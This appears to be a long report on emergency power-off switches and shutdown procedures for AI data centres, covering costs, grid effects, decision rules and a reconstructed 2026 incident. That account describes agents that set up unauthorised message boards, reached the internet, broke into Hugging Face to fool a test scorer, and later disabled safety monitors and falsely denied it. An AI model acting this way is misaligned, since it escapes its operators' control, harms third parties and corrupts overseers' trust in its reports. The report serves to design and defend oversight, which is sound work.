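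People sometimes mistake an EPO button beside a door for the door release. At a financial institution with $3 trillion under management, a delivery person trying to leave found a grey button for the door and a red one for the power, and pressed the red one, causing an outage that lasted hours. In *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of Failure*, a talk for engineers, King calls the EPO "infamous" for this confusion. Contributors to Donelan's thread describe a maintenance crew who backed into an uncovered button while carrying drywall, and an operator who leaned on one during a school visit. In the same discussion, rgt (2021) describes a fire-suppression test that cut the power, which the tester had not expected.

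These stories show that false trips happen but give little idea of how often. Richard Sawyer, the engineer whose talk Miller covered, presented the nearest thing to a rate in 2007, using data from two UPS vendors. One counted 20 EPO incidents between January 2002 and June 2003, or 13 per cent of its UPS failures. The other blamed the EPO for 26 per cent of failures caused by human error. Sawyer also said that a large number of activations were sabotage, but Miller's report gives no figure.

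The larger claim that the EPO causes 25 to 50 per cent of all unplanned shutdowns deserves little weight, because it is a vendor's old estimate. The 26 per cent figure covers only human-error failures, so the EPO's share of all shutdowns in that vendor's data would be smaller unless it also caused many failures of other kinds.

Recent evidence suggests a lower figure, though it isn't conclusive. For *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) surveyed operators who had suffered significant power-related outages. UPS failures were the most common cause, followed by transfer switches and generators, and the EPO was not among the seven leading causes. Accidental presses may have been counted under another cause, however, because Donnellan and colleagues generally treat human error as a contributor to an outage rather than its root cause.

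Most of these accidents would be much less likely with the guarded, separately wired AI switch described earlier, which nobody would mistake for a door release. The risk shown by the California case would remain, since a technician with authorised access and a grievance could defeat a cover. Turner and colleagues recommended training, fewer outsiders in critical rooms, and treating employees and contractors well enough that they take pride in the work. The last of these may be the only one aimed at saboteurs.

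### What certification actually says

None of the main certification rules forbids an emergency power-off (EPO) button. TIA-942, a US telecommunications standard with its own four rating levels, requires one at any level only if the local authority does, according to EPI's *The computer room of a data center does not have an EPO*. If local rules don't address the matter, the owner may choose whether to install one. The button should have a cover and a warning label, unless local rules prohibit covers because they slow people down.

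The emergency power off (EPO) button has almost no bearing on a site's Uptime Institute tier. A Tier IV site has to survive human errors, but Traver lists EPO activations, even accidental ones, as an exception, along with sabotage. A site can therefore hold the highest certification and still have a button that cuts its power, so an owner who says that certification rules out an off switch is mistaken.

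Turner and colleagues accepted the EPO at Tier IV because safety codes leave operators exposed to it, but an assessor might be less forgiving of a switch that no fire code requires. The exception also covers only a person activating the switch. A relay that fails and opens both power paths on its own is an ordinary component fault, which a Tier IV site must survive. A second trip circuit makes the switch more likely to work but adds another possible source of false trips. The standard solution in safety engineering is to run three circuits and cut power only when at least two signal a trip. Tier III has a milder requirement, that staff can service the switch without shutting down the hall.

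### Whether training halls already accept less

Training a model is a batch job that runs for weeks or months, and no customer needs it to run without interruption. If developers already build training halls with less redundancy than cloud halls, the uptime objection to an off switch should be weaker there.

Donnellan and colleagues report that developers built some large training sites quickly, with relatively low resilience and designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining. Training runs at these sites also stop and restart repeatedly because computer components fail. But they also report a more recent trend towards Tier III. Uptime Institute's *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* (2026) argues that most builders won't skimp on resilience, because the computers cost so much more than the power equipment that leaving them idle would waste more money. It cites Applied Digital,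 which lost more than $60 million in production through outages in early 2024, when it was hosting cryptocurrency miners. The Uptime Institute sells certification, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning seems sound, since a more expensive machine costs more per idle hour.

Surveys don't show much demand for low redundancy among smaller operators either. In Uptime Institute's *AI Training and Infrastructure Survey 2025* (2025), about half of 69 operators who train AI in their own buildings or rented space said they had fully fault-tolerant infrastructure for it. The sample is small, respondents could choose several answers, and few of the operators are likely to resemble a frontier developer with a gigawatt campus.

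*Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) reports how ten organisations saw the trade-off at a roundtable in January 2025. They expected no redundancy for individual training machines, since the hardware costs too much to duplicate. They worried more about a site-wide outage, which could lose the model and force training to restart from the beginning. Checkpoints stored outside the hall reduce that risk, but the group knew of no agreed method for deciding how often to save them. They agreed that resilience becomes more critical once the trained model is serving customers.

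Training halls tolerate interruption better than cloud halls, more because of the work they do than how they are built. A developer may well pay for Tier III power and still accept a deliberate stop every few years if the checkpoints are good. The uptime objection still mostly applies to inference, where the model answers customers' requests. Only 11 per cent of operators in Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (2025) had suffered an outage that affected AI work, but trouble with customers' service-level agreements was among the main consequences for those that had.

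### Keeping AI chips apart from other computing

The uptime objection is strongest when the switch also shuts down services that have nothing to do with the AI system, such as a payroll service in the next row of racks. Putting AI chips in their own hall, on their own power zone, would keep those other services running. The AI chips shouldn't be difficult to identify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that US export controls already single out certain chips as AI chips. O'Neil's roundtable suggested mixed-tier facilities, where halls in the same building have different levels of resilience. An operator could then keep its strictest uptime guarantees for the halls that the switch doesn't control.

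In practice the separation is incomplete. Uptime Institute's *No single hosting model dominates AI training* (2026) finds training spread over several types of facility. The institute also expects that most new data centres will need to be able to run mixed work, since owners can't predict what tenants will want in several years. Of the 41 operators in its 2025 survey that did both training and inference, about seven in ten used the same infrastructure for both. On shared machines, stopping a dangerous training run also stops the model that customers are using.

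A developer with a dedicated training hall can answer most of the uptime objection by separating the hall from the rest of the site. If the AI hall also serves customers, separation still protects everyone else's computing, but the developer needs spare capacity at another site, or contracts that allow for a stop, to protect its own service. The agent harness is harder to separate than the chips because it often runs on ordinary servers beside other customers' virtual machines. Shutting down only the AI hall keeps those customers online but also leaves the harness running.

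## What a stop costs

A sudden power cut immediately destroys a little of an AI operator's work, then leaves its hardware idle for hours. It also disrupts users and unrelated customers in the same building, and some equipment may fail during shutdown or restart. If the site is big enough, the cut also disturbs the electricity grid, which mostly affects people other than the operator.

### Losses inside the building

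After a stop, a training run has to repeat the work done since its last checkpoint, which averages half the interval between checkpoints. Saving more often reduces this loss but takes up more of the chips' time. Suppose the chips wait s minutes for each save, the run saves every T minutes, and a fault interrupts it every M minutes on average. Saving wastes a fraction s/T of the chips' time, and repeated work wastes about T/(2M). The total is smallest when T = √(2sM). With one-minute saves and a fault every five hours, the best interval is about 24 minutes, and an emergency shutdown would destroy 12 minutes of work on average.

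Bigger clusters have more faults, so operators have the strongest reason to save often on the largest runs. Frequent saving also limits how much work an emergency shutdown can destroy. Some training systems, however, keep their newest checkpoints in the memory of neighbouring servers, because writing to storage is slower. This works well when one server fails, but a power cut to the whole hall erases those copies, and the run has to go back to the last checkpoint in storage. Donnellan and colleagues warn that after a major power or cooling failure at a training site, the lost work alone could be expensive, even if no customer notices.

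Idle chips usually cost far more than lost work. Most of the cost of an AI chip is its purchase price, which the owner has to recover over a few years whether the chip is running or not. Electricity is a small part of the cost. If a chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, and power costs $50 per megawatt-hour, switching it off saves 7.5 cents an hour, while the chip rents for perhaps $2 an hour.

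How a stop affects users depends on what they were doing. Someone chatting with a model can wait or go to a competitor. A company that has built a product on the model will have an outage too. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer's files may leave them in two places. Data centre customers who don't use the model lose service only if the switch also shuts down their machines.

Physical damage is harder to predict. If the chips and the cooling stop together, the chips are at little risk because they no longer produce heat. The danger is a partial cut, in which the cooling fails while the racks keep running on their batteries. Liquid-cooled chips can then overheat quickly because the coolant has stopped moving, and the servers are protected only if their automatic shutdown works. An AI switch that leaves the cooling on avoids most of this risk. Some old fans, disks and power supplies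 will still fail when staff turn them back on.

### Getting the hall running again

Staff can't safely restore power to everything at once. Transformers and server power supplies draw a surge of current when they start, and thousands starting together could trip the breakers again. For a hall of 100,000 chips, a plausible schedule might be:

- two hours to inspect the equipment and release the locks on the breakers by hand
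- two hours to energise the switchboard, UPS and cooling, and let temperatures settle
- four hours to power up the racks in 20 blocks, 12 minutes apart
- three hours to test the chips and network links and remove faulty servers
- one hour to load the checkpoint and confirm that training has resumed correctly

That adds up to 12 hours. The times are assumptions, and a hall whose staff have never practised a restart could take much longer. A training run that needs every chip can't resume until the last block is running, but an inference service can reopen sooner, one replica of the model at a time.

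The schedule also starts only after somebody decides that restarting is safe. At $2 per chip-hour, each day spent on that decision costs $4.8 million in idle chips.

### The effect on the grid

A power grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. North American generators run in sync at 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. When a very large load suddenly disconnects, the turbines supply more power than the grid uses, so the generators speed up and the frequency rises. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or cause more machines to disconnect.

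On the evening of 10 July 2024, an equipment failure in Virginia led about 1,500 megawatts of load, all of it data centres, to drop off the grid. A surge-protection device had failed on a 230,000-volt line, and the controls kept trying to switch the line back on, which caused six faults in 82 seconds, according to the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids. The grid's frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which support voltage. NERC judged that neither frequency nor voltage had risen far enough to threaten reliability.

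The loss came from about 60 separate data-centre loads on 25 to 30 substations, each between 2 and 85 MW (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*). Many of these sites had controls that switch them to backup power after repeated voltage dips, typically three in a minute, and keep them there until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW therefore stayed off the grid for hours.

The second event was more than twice as large. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose on another 230,000-volt line. Early press reports, repeated in The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*, put the lost load at about 3.1 gigawatts. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, puts it at about 3.8 gigawatts, the largest such loss it has experienced (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). The grid's frequency rose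 to 60.092 Hz.

That load disconnected in two waves. According to PJM, the first wave removed 2,970 MW and raised the grid's voltage, and the high voltage then caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. These findings are preliminary, and the two figures add up to slightly more than the total. PJM's operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

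In both cases the data centres moved to backup power, so the chips mostly kept computing. The grid lost the load much as it would have if someone had opened a breaker at each site. The two events are therefore fairly good evidence of how the grid would react to a mass shutdown, but not of what stopping the computers would cost. A deliberate shutdown may disturb the grid less, since it wouldn't begin with a damaged transmission line.

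A single hall of 100,000 chips, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, draws 150 MW, a tenth of the 2024 loss and about 4 per cent of the 2026 loss. If frequency rises in proportion, cutting that load would raise it by about 0.005 Hz at most. The grid has also handled many drops of this size. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, cites a NERC count for 2025 of two data-centre reductions above 1,000 MW and many more above 100 MW. The effect on local voltage could be greater than these comparisons suggest, because all 150 MW would disappear from one place.

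Switching off a gigawatt campus, or several sites at once, poses a greater risk to the grid. ERCOT, which runs the separate and smaller grid that covers most of Texas, has found that its frequency can safely withstand a sudden loss of at most 3,200 MW of load. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) found four groups of large loads, mostly computing, that could each exceed this limit if a grid disturbance disconnected them while they were using their full approved capacity. Each group currently draws less than the limit, but shutting down many Texas data centres at the same moment could still exceed it.

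### What a staged cut would change

A staged cut would give generators and voltage equipment time to respond to each drop, and neighbouring data centres would be less likely to disconnect as well. In 2026 the two waves came 67 seconds apart, and equipment to lower the voltage was still being switched more than three minutes after the first. Cutting a 1,000 MW campus in five steps of 200 MW, one minute apart, would take four minutes.

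Shutting down in steps leaves some machines running for up to four more minutes, while the agent may still be active. Staff can reduce the danger by first shutting off the machines that run the suspect model and its harness. If a training run spans the whole campus, the first step also stops the run, because it needs all its chips, but the remaining servers can still execute other code. For a 150 MW hall, the benefit to the grid looks too small to justify any delay.

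A better approach for a large campus may be to plan for the sudden loss of its entire load. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a voluntary guideline, advises grid operators to prepare for the largest drop in demand they expect. It also recommends that large sites give advance notice of planned step changes and keep a contact on duty day and night. An emergency leaves no time for advance notice, but a developer can tell the grid operator beforehand that the switch exists and how much load it removes, and phone as soon as someone uses it. If the grid can absorb the full drop, staff don't have to slow the shutdown.

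Bringing the load back needs the same care. NERC warns in its review of the 2024 event that a large block of load returning without control can also upset voltage and balance. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued in May, tells planners to collect each site's expected ramp rates, both up and down, and its reconnection timing. Savalia argues that data centres owe the grid "a restore sequence, not just a trip setting". A hall that powers up in blocks already has most of a restore sequence.

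US regulators have ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of 2026, and PJM expects requirements in 2027 for data centres to stay connected through minor grid disturbances. Those requirements are meant to keep data centres from disconnecting too readily when the grid has a problem. They should still allow an operator to disconnect deliberately because of a problem inside the data centre.

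### A worked example

Suppose an operator cuts the power to a hall of 100,000 chips, nearly all of them training one model, and takes 12 hours to restart it. Alternatively, the operator could isolate the whole building from outside networks for two hours while training continues. Every input below is an assumption.

| Loss | Assumption | 12-hour power cut | Two-hour isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | $2 per chip-hour | $2.4 million | None |
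| Lost training | 15 minutes since the last checkpoint | $50,000 | None |
| Interrupted users | $100,000 an hour | $1.2 million | $200,000 |
| One unrelated customer | Credits on a $1 million monthly contract | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Repairs | 30 servers at $25,000 each | $750,000 | None |
| Staff and contractors | Lump sums | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | | $5 million | $500,000 |

Idle chips cost $200,000 an hour, so 12 hours cost $2.4 million, nearly half the total. Lost training accounts for only 1 per cent of the total. Saving checkpoints twice as often would save about $25,000, while halving the restart time would cut the cost of idle chips and interrupted users by $1.8 million. An operator that wants cheaper shutdowns should therefore practise the restart first.

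The other large variable is who else shares the power. With 20 such customers instead of one, the total would rise to $10.7 million.

A $5 million outage is expensive by ordinary standards. In the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, reported by Donnellan and colleagues, 57 per cent of respondents said their most recent major outage had cost more than $100,000, and one in five said it had cost more than $1 million. Those figures come from data centres of many kinds. In a hall of this size, the idle chips alone cost more than $1 million after five hours.

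### When a stop is worth its price

A simple rule compares the cost of a stop with the harm it can be expected to prevent:

**Stop when p × H × a > C**

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm if it is, a is the share of that harm the stop would avert, and C is the cost of stopping. If C is $5 million, H is $1 billion and a is 0.5, the threshold for p is 5 million ÷ (1 billion × 0.5), or 1 per cent.

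With a threshold that low, most justified stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. If there are 100 alarms, each with a 1 per cent chance of being real, stopping every time costs $500 million and averts an average of $500 million of harm. Somebody who stops at this threshold will break even on average but look mistaken about 99 times out of 100. A company that punishes staff for each false alarm will push them towards a much higher threshold.

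The power cut should also be compared with cheaper stops. If the $500,000 network isolation averts 40 per cent of the harm, it is worth doing when the probability that the danger is real is above 0.125 per cent, or 1 in 800. Cutting the power instead costs $4.5 million more and averts another 10 per cent of the harm, or $100 million if the danger is real, so it is worth the extra money only when that probability is above 4.5 per cent.

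| Probability that the danger is real | Expected net gain from isolation | Expected net gain from a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.5 million | –$2.5 million |
| 2% | $7.5 million | $5 million |
| 4.5% | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |
| 10% | $39.5 million | $45 million |

At 2 per cent, the power cut is better than doing nothing, but isolation is better still. This ranking depends heavily on how well isolation works. If the agent has compromised some of the equipment that enforces isolation, and isolation averts only 20 per cent of the harm, the power cut is better above 1.5 per cent.

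Staff can also isolate first and cut the power later if the evidence gets worse. Doing both could cost up to $5.5 million, but isolation gives staff time to investigate, and often they won't need to cut the power.

### An older model as a fallback

A developer can make a stop less disruptive by keeping an older, safer model ready on servers elsewhere. When staff stop the current model, the service sends customers' requests to the older one, so users get weaker answers instead of an outage.

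If a fallback prevents three-quarters of the loss from interrupted users, the power cut in the example costs $4.1 million instead of $5 million, and its threshold falls from 1 per cent to 0.82 per cent. The cost of isolation also falls, to $350,000, and the extra step from isolation to a power cut is worth taking above 3.75 per cent instead of 4.5 per cent. The saving is modest because the hall mostly trains models, and a fallback does nothing for an interrupted training run. A hall that mostly serves customers would save much more.

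Spare chips are the main expense. Holding 5,000 in reserve at $2 an hour each would cost about $88 million a year and would save $900,000 per stop. The fallback makes financial sense only on chips that have other work, such as running research jobs that can pause at short notice or already serving the older model to customers who haven't moved to the new one.

The servers running the older fallback model have to be outside the zone the switch controls, and staff need good reason to think the agent hasn't reached them. The servers must also refuse requests from the suspect agent, because its harness could otherwise switch to the fallback model. The older model is "safer" in that it is less capable or has a longer record of acceptable behaviour, but neither guarantees that it is safe.

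### Where the rule fails

The arithmetic fails when the harm has no upper limit. If someone puts an infinite value on avoiding human extinction, any probability above zero justifies a stop, and the hall could never run. The rule also gives no basis for choosing between isolation and a power cut, because both have an infinite expected benefit. A very large finite value causes nearly the same problem. If a stop costs $5 million and would avert half of a $10 trillion harm, it is justified once the probability of that harm exceeds one in a million, and no alarm could distinguish a risk slightly above that threshold from one slightly below. For harms on this scale, an operator would do better to decide in advance which events require a stop and how many false trips it will accept.

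Even with a sensible figure for the harm, the probability may be a guess, because there is no long record of escaped AI systems from which to calculate it. In the example, an engineer who estimates 0.2 per cent would leave the power on, while one who estimates 5 per cent would cut it. A manager who dislikes stopping can also pick a low number afterwards to justify the decision. The rule is more useful if staff start from the threshold and ask whether they are confident that the probability is below 1 per cent. If they aren't, they have a case for stopping, and a stronger case for isolation because its threshold is much lower.

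The costs and the harm also fall on different people. If the developer would bear only $50 million of the $1 billion in harm, through lawsuits and lost business, the $5 million power cut is worthwhile to it only above 20 per cent, while the threshold for everyone together is still 1 per cent. A company that honestly applies the rule to its own losses can therefore wait far too long to cut the power.

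Waiting for stronger evidence can also make a stop less worthwhile, because evidence that the danger is real may also be evidence that a stop will avert less of the harm. When the first odd log entry appears, the probability of danger might be 1 per cent and a power cut might avert half the harm, for an expected benefit of $5 million. An hour later, staff might find signs that the agent has copied itself to another company's servers. The probability is now 20 per cent, but the cut would avert only 2 per cent of the harm, so its expected benefit has fallen to $4 million, which is less than the cost of stopping.

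## Deciding to stop: alarms, authority and time

Since a stop can lose most of its value within an hour, an operator should settle beforehand who may order one and how long they have to decide. The decision has five parts:

1. an alarm, which may come from a monitoring tool, an employee or an outside victim
2. a check by the staff on duty of whether the alarm is false
3. a named person, with a deputy, who may order the stop without asking anyone else
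4. a time limit on the check
5. a default that takes effect if the limit passes and nobody has answered

The easiest part of a shutdown procedure to forget is the default, which is what happens if nobody makes a decision. If the default is to keep the data centre running, an unanswered phone call at 3 a.m. has the same effect as a decision not to shut it down.

*Deployment Corrections* by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) is an early framework of this kind. It draws on incident response in cybersecurity and sets out four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. The corrections range from restricting particular users or features to shutting a model down. But the framework is for models that a developer has released to customers through an interface it controls, and the model behind the most serious incident so far had never been released.

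### The warnings before the intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. They ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol did less.

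The first signs came months earlier. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on a shared internal server, asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became an unauthorised message board. On 26 May agents used the same server to reach the internet. At about that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the later alarms didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

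On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among the warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. It is probably the most instructive of them, because the alarm worked and responders correctly identified the source, but they had no rule for what to do next.

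On 4 July, a day after the agents gained administrator access to the server, their traffic overloaded it and it went down. The next day responders found an unauthorised account on the server, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the server with the known weaknesses blocked, but staff did not ask whether the agents that had compromised it should run again before cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

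### The intrusion and its containment

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on a new message board. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents extracted confidential data from one of Hugging Face's production servers. That afternoon they ran their own commands on a production server, and in less than 13 hours they went from controlling a single server process to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

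OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. The organisations counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

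Hugging Face contained the attack on its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an AI-assisted tool connected several warning signals. Staff then closed the route the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. They didn't yet know whose agents these were. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

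OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on its internal network, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attackers. In its public statement the next day, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems before the two companies shared their findings.

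| Date (UTC) | Who acted | What they stopped or revoked |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | OpenAI | Took the compromised server offline, revoked agents' credentials, then rebuilt it |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Removed the agents' access, rebuilt machines, revoked and replaced credentials |
| 19 July, from 17:37 | OpenAI | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, first hours | OpenAI | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas they used for messages |
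| 20 July | OpenAI | Blocked ExploitGym from starting again and cut the research sandboxes' outbound network access |
| By 23 July | OpenAI | Shut down the known workloads of the research model's family and locked its weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI | Stopped all training and inference related to the research model, and to models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI | Shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic |

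The last three rows show how long it took to find everything. Although OpenAI owned the machines and was looking hard, it did not find another running version of the model until nine days after identifying its agents as the likely attackers.

Published dates for the attack differ, mostly because they refer to different events. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. But it puts the time inside the company's infrastructure at roughly two and a half days, which fits OpenAI's dates. The earlier actions were preparation on other companies' services.

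*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, based on a conference talk. The later technical report, which is the better source, gives 17 July. Press accounts say OpenAI learned of the breach "a week" afterwards, but that is measured from the end of the attack, and OpenAI learned of it nine days after the attack started.

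### Where the time went

A hard off switch would not have shortened most of this delay. When OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, more than six days had passed since the last recorded action against Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI could have cut power to every agent within one second, it would still have been six days late, because nobody there knew there was anything to stop. Someone who had understood the events of 26 May, 27 June or 5 July could have prevented the intrusion with an ordinary software command.

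A switch would have helped if somebody had recognised the attack on 11 July. It would have stopped the agents from sending more commands, but the programs they had left on Hugging Face's servers would have kept running until Hugging Face removed them.

The decision itself caused a smaller part of the delay. The first stop came at 17:37 on 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert at 12:03. OpenAI's report says in one place that the company stopped the evaluations "shortly after" investigating the alert. But according to the report's timeline, agents had stolen credentials by 14:43 that let them read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying server. A rule that forced a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have taken effect at 12:33, before either event.

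### OpenAI's revised procedure

OpenAI has since adopted a rule of that kind. It has extended chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another AI system reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, as well as its actions. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment themselves.

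OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives responders 30 minutes from receiving the page to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff therefore now need a reason to let a run continue, which reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news summary of the technical report, states that unresolved alerts pause work automatically, but the report itself leaves that decision to the teams. In August, OpenAI was still building the tools to end an evaluation when nobody responds to a page. Its stated end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

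OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a test of this claim. OpenAI also says it used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so a good result on the July records may not carry over to a different incident. Even after a page, someone still has to decide to stop the run. The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the run continued.

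The first known test of the new procedure came on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the network restrictions of its training environment and reached the internet. OpenAI needed 2.5 hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*), although the two 30-minute targets add up to one hour. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. By OpenAI's account, a monitor caught this agent, so the weak point had shifted since July from recognising the danger to stopping it.

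The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a news report, describes Control Room, the central service OpenAI now uses to stop its models. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. Once somebody stops a job, Control Room rejects its requests. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software can reuse a recent permission for a short time. A monitoring model can also order a stop without human involvement.

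If Control Room fails or comes under attack, it blocks all requests until it recovers. This default already applies to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company plans to extend it to the rest. The default is safer, but it means a fault in one service can halt all the research at once. Control Room is still software, and it can stop only the models that send it requests for approval. OpenAI checks continuously for models running outside it.

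In October two OpenAI agents interfered with alarm systems. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app turned off alerts meant for the security team while fixing a testing system. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring.

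Either way, an operator can no longer take a quiet alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. A monitor should therefore send a regular signal that it is working, to a system the agent can't reach. A missing signal should count as an alarm and start the same 30-minute clock.

### A time budget

Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on what the agent could do in that time. One of the worst things it could do is copy its model's weights to a computer outside the operator's control.

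Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit a second, and 800 seconds, about 13 minutes, at 10 gigabits a second. A 30-minute window for deciding to shut down is therefore short enough to stop the copy on the slower connection but far too long on the faster one. At about 4.4 gigabits a second, the copy takes 30 minutes.

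| Time from start of copying to stop | Copied at 1 gigabit a second | Copied at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.23 terabytes | 2.3 terabytes |
| 1 hour (both OpenAI targets used in full) | 0.45 terabytes | 4.5 terabytes |
| 2.5 hours (20 September) | 1.1 terabytes | 11 terabytes |
| 5 hours 34 minutes (19 July) | 2.5 terabytes | 25 terabytes |

OpenAI has not reported that agents copied any weights in either incident, and the internet access in September was limited. The last two rows only show what delays of that length would allow over a fast connection.

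The table is also somewhat optimistic. An agent may start copying before anyone raises an alarm. It may also shrink the file first. Storing each number in a quarter of the space, with some loss of quality, would reduce the terabyte to 250 gigabytes, which takes 33 minutes to copy at 1 gigabit a second. Responders who used their full half-hour would then have three minutes to spare, and would be too late if the notification had also taken half an hour.

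Limiting the connection is probably easier than making people decide faster. If the servers that hold the weights can send out no more than 100 megabits a second in total, sending the full terabyte takes about 22 hours and sending the compressed copy takes about 5.6 hours. The operator has to enforce that limit on equipment the agent can't reconfigure, and legitimate transfers of weights need a separate, supervised route. With the limit in place, a 30-minute check is safe against this danger.

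Other harms need far less data. Any connection can carry a password or access key almost instantly. On 11 July agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and 26 minutes later, at 05:04, they posted working credentials on their message board. Even a team paged at the moment of the first theft could have kept within the rule and been too late. When an agent already has access to another company's systems, the team should pause first and check afterwards.

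### One authorised person or two

When two people share the authority to order a stop, either may be able to act alone or both may have to agree. Suppose each person, acting alone, fails to order a stop in 20 per cent of real emergencies because they are asleep, out of reach or unconvinced, and orders one in 5 per cent of false alarms.

| Who can order the stop | Real emergencies missed | False alarms that lead to a stop | Average loss per alarm |
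|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 5% | $1.3 million |
| Either of two people | 4% | 9.75% | $0.7 million |
| Two people who must agree | 36% | 0.25% | $1.8 million |

The last column gives the cost of all stops plus the harm that a stop would have averted. The figures are for the earlier example, in which a $5 million power cut averts half of a $1 billion harm, if 1 per cent of alarms are real.

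Requiring two people to agree makes sense when acting wrongly is the greater danger, which is why armed forces require it for nuclear weapons. Here a missed emergency costs 100 times as much as a false trip, so it is better to let either person act. With these figures, requiring both becomes cheaper only when a stop costs more than about $16 million. The cost of relying on a single person always falls between those of the other two arrangements, so it is never the cheapest choice.

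The calculation assumes that the two people judge independently, but they often don't. Two engineers looking at the same screen tend to make the same mistake, and a junior one may wait for the senior one. The deputy should preferably work in a different team and see the alarm directly. The July record supports this, since one OpenAI team had noticed the forbidden internet access in May, but the people handling later alarms did not know its significance.

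Giving more people the authority to stop the hall also increases the risk that someone will do it out of malice, as the technician at California's grid data centre did. An operator can limit that risk by letting either person pause a run or isolate a network, and reserving the power cut for a shorter list of people. Two people should have to agree to a restart, because restarting by mistake can bring the danger back, which is worse than leaving chips idle for longer than necessary. On 7 July, a second person might have asked what the agents had been doing with administrator access.

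### People or automatic triggers

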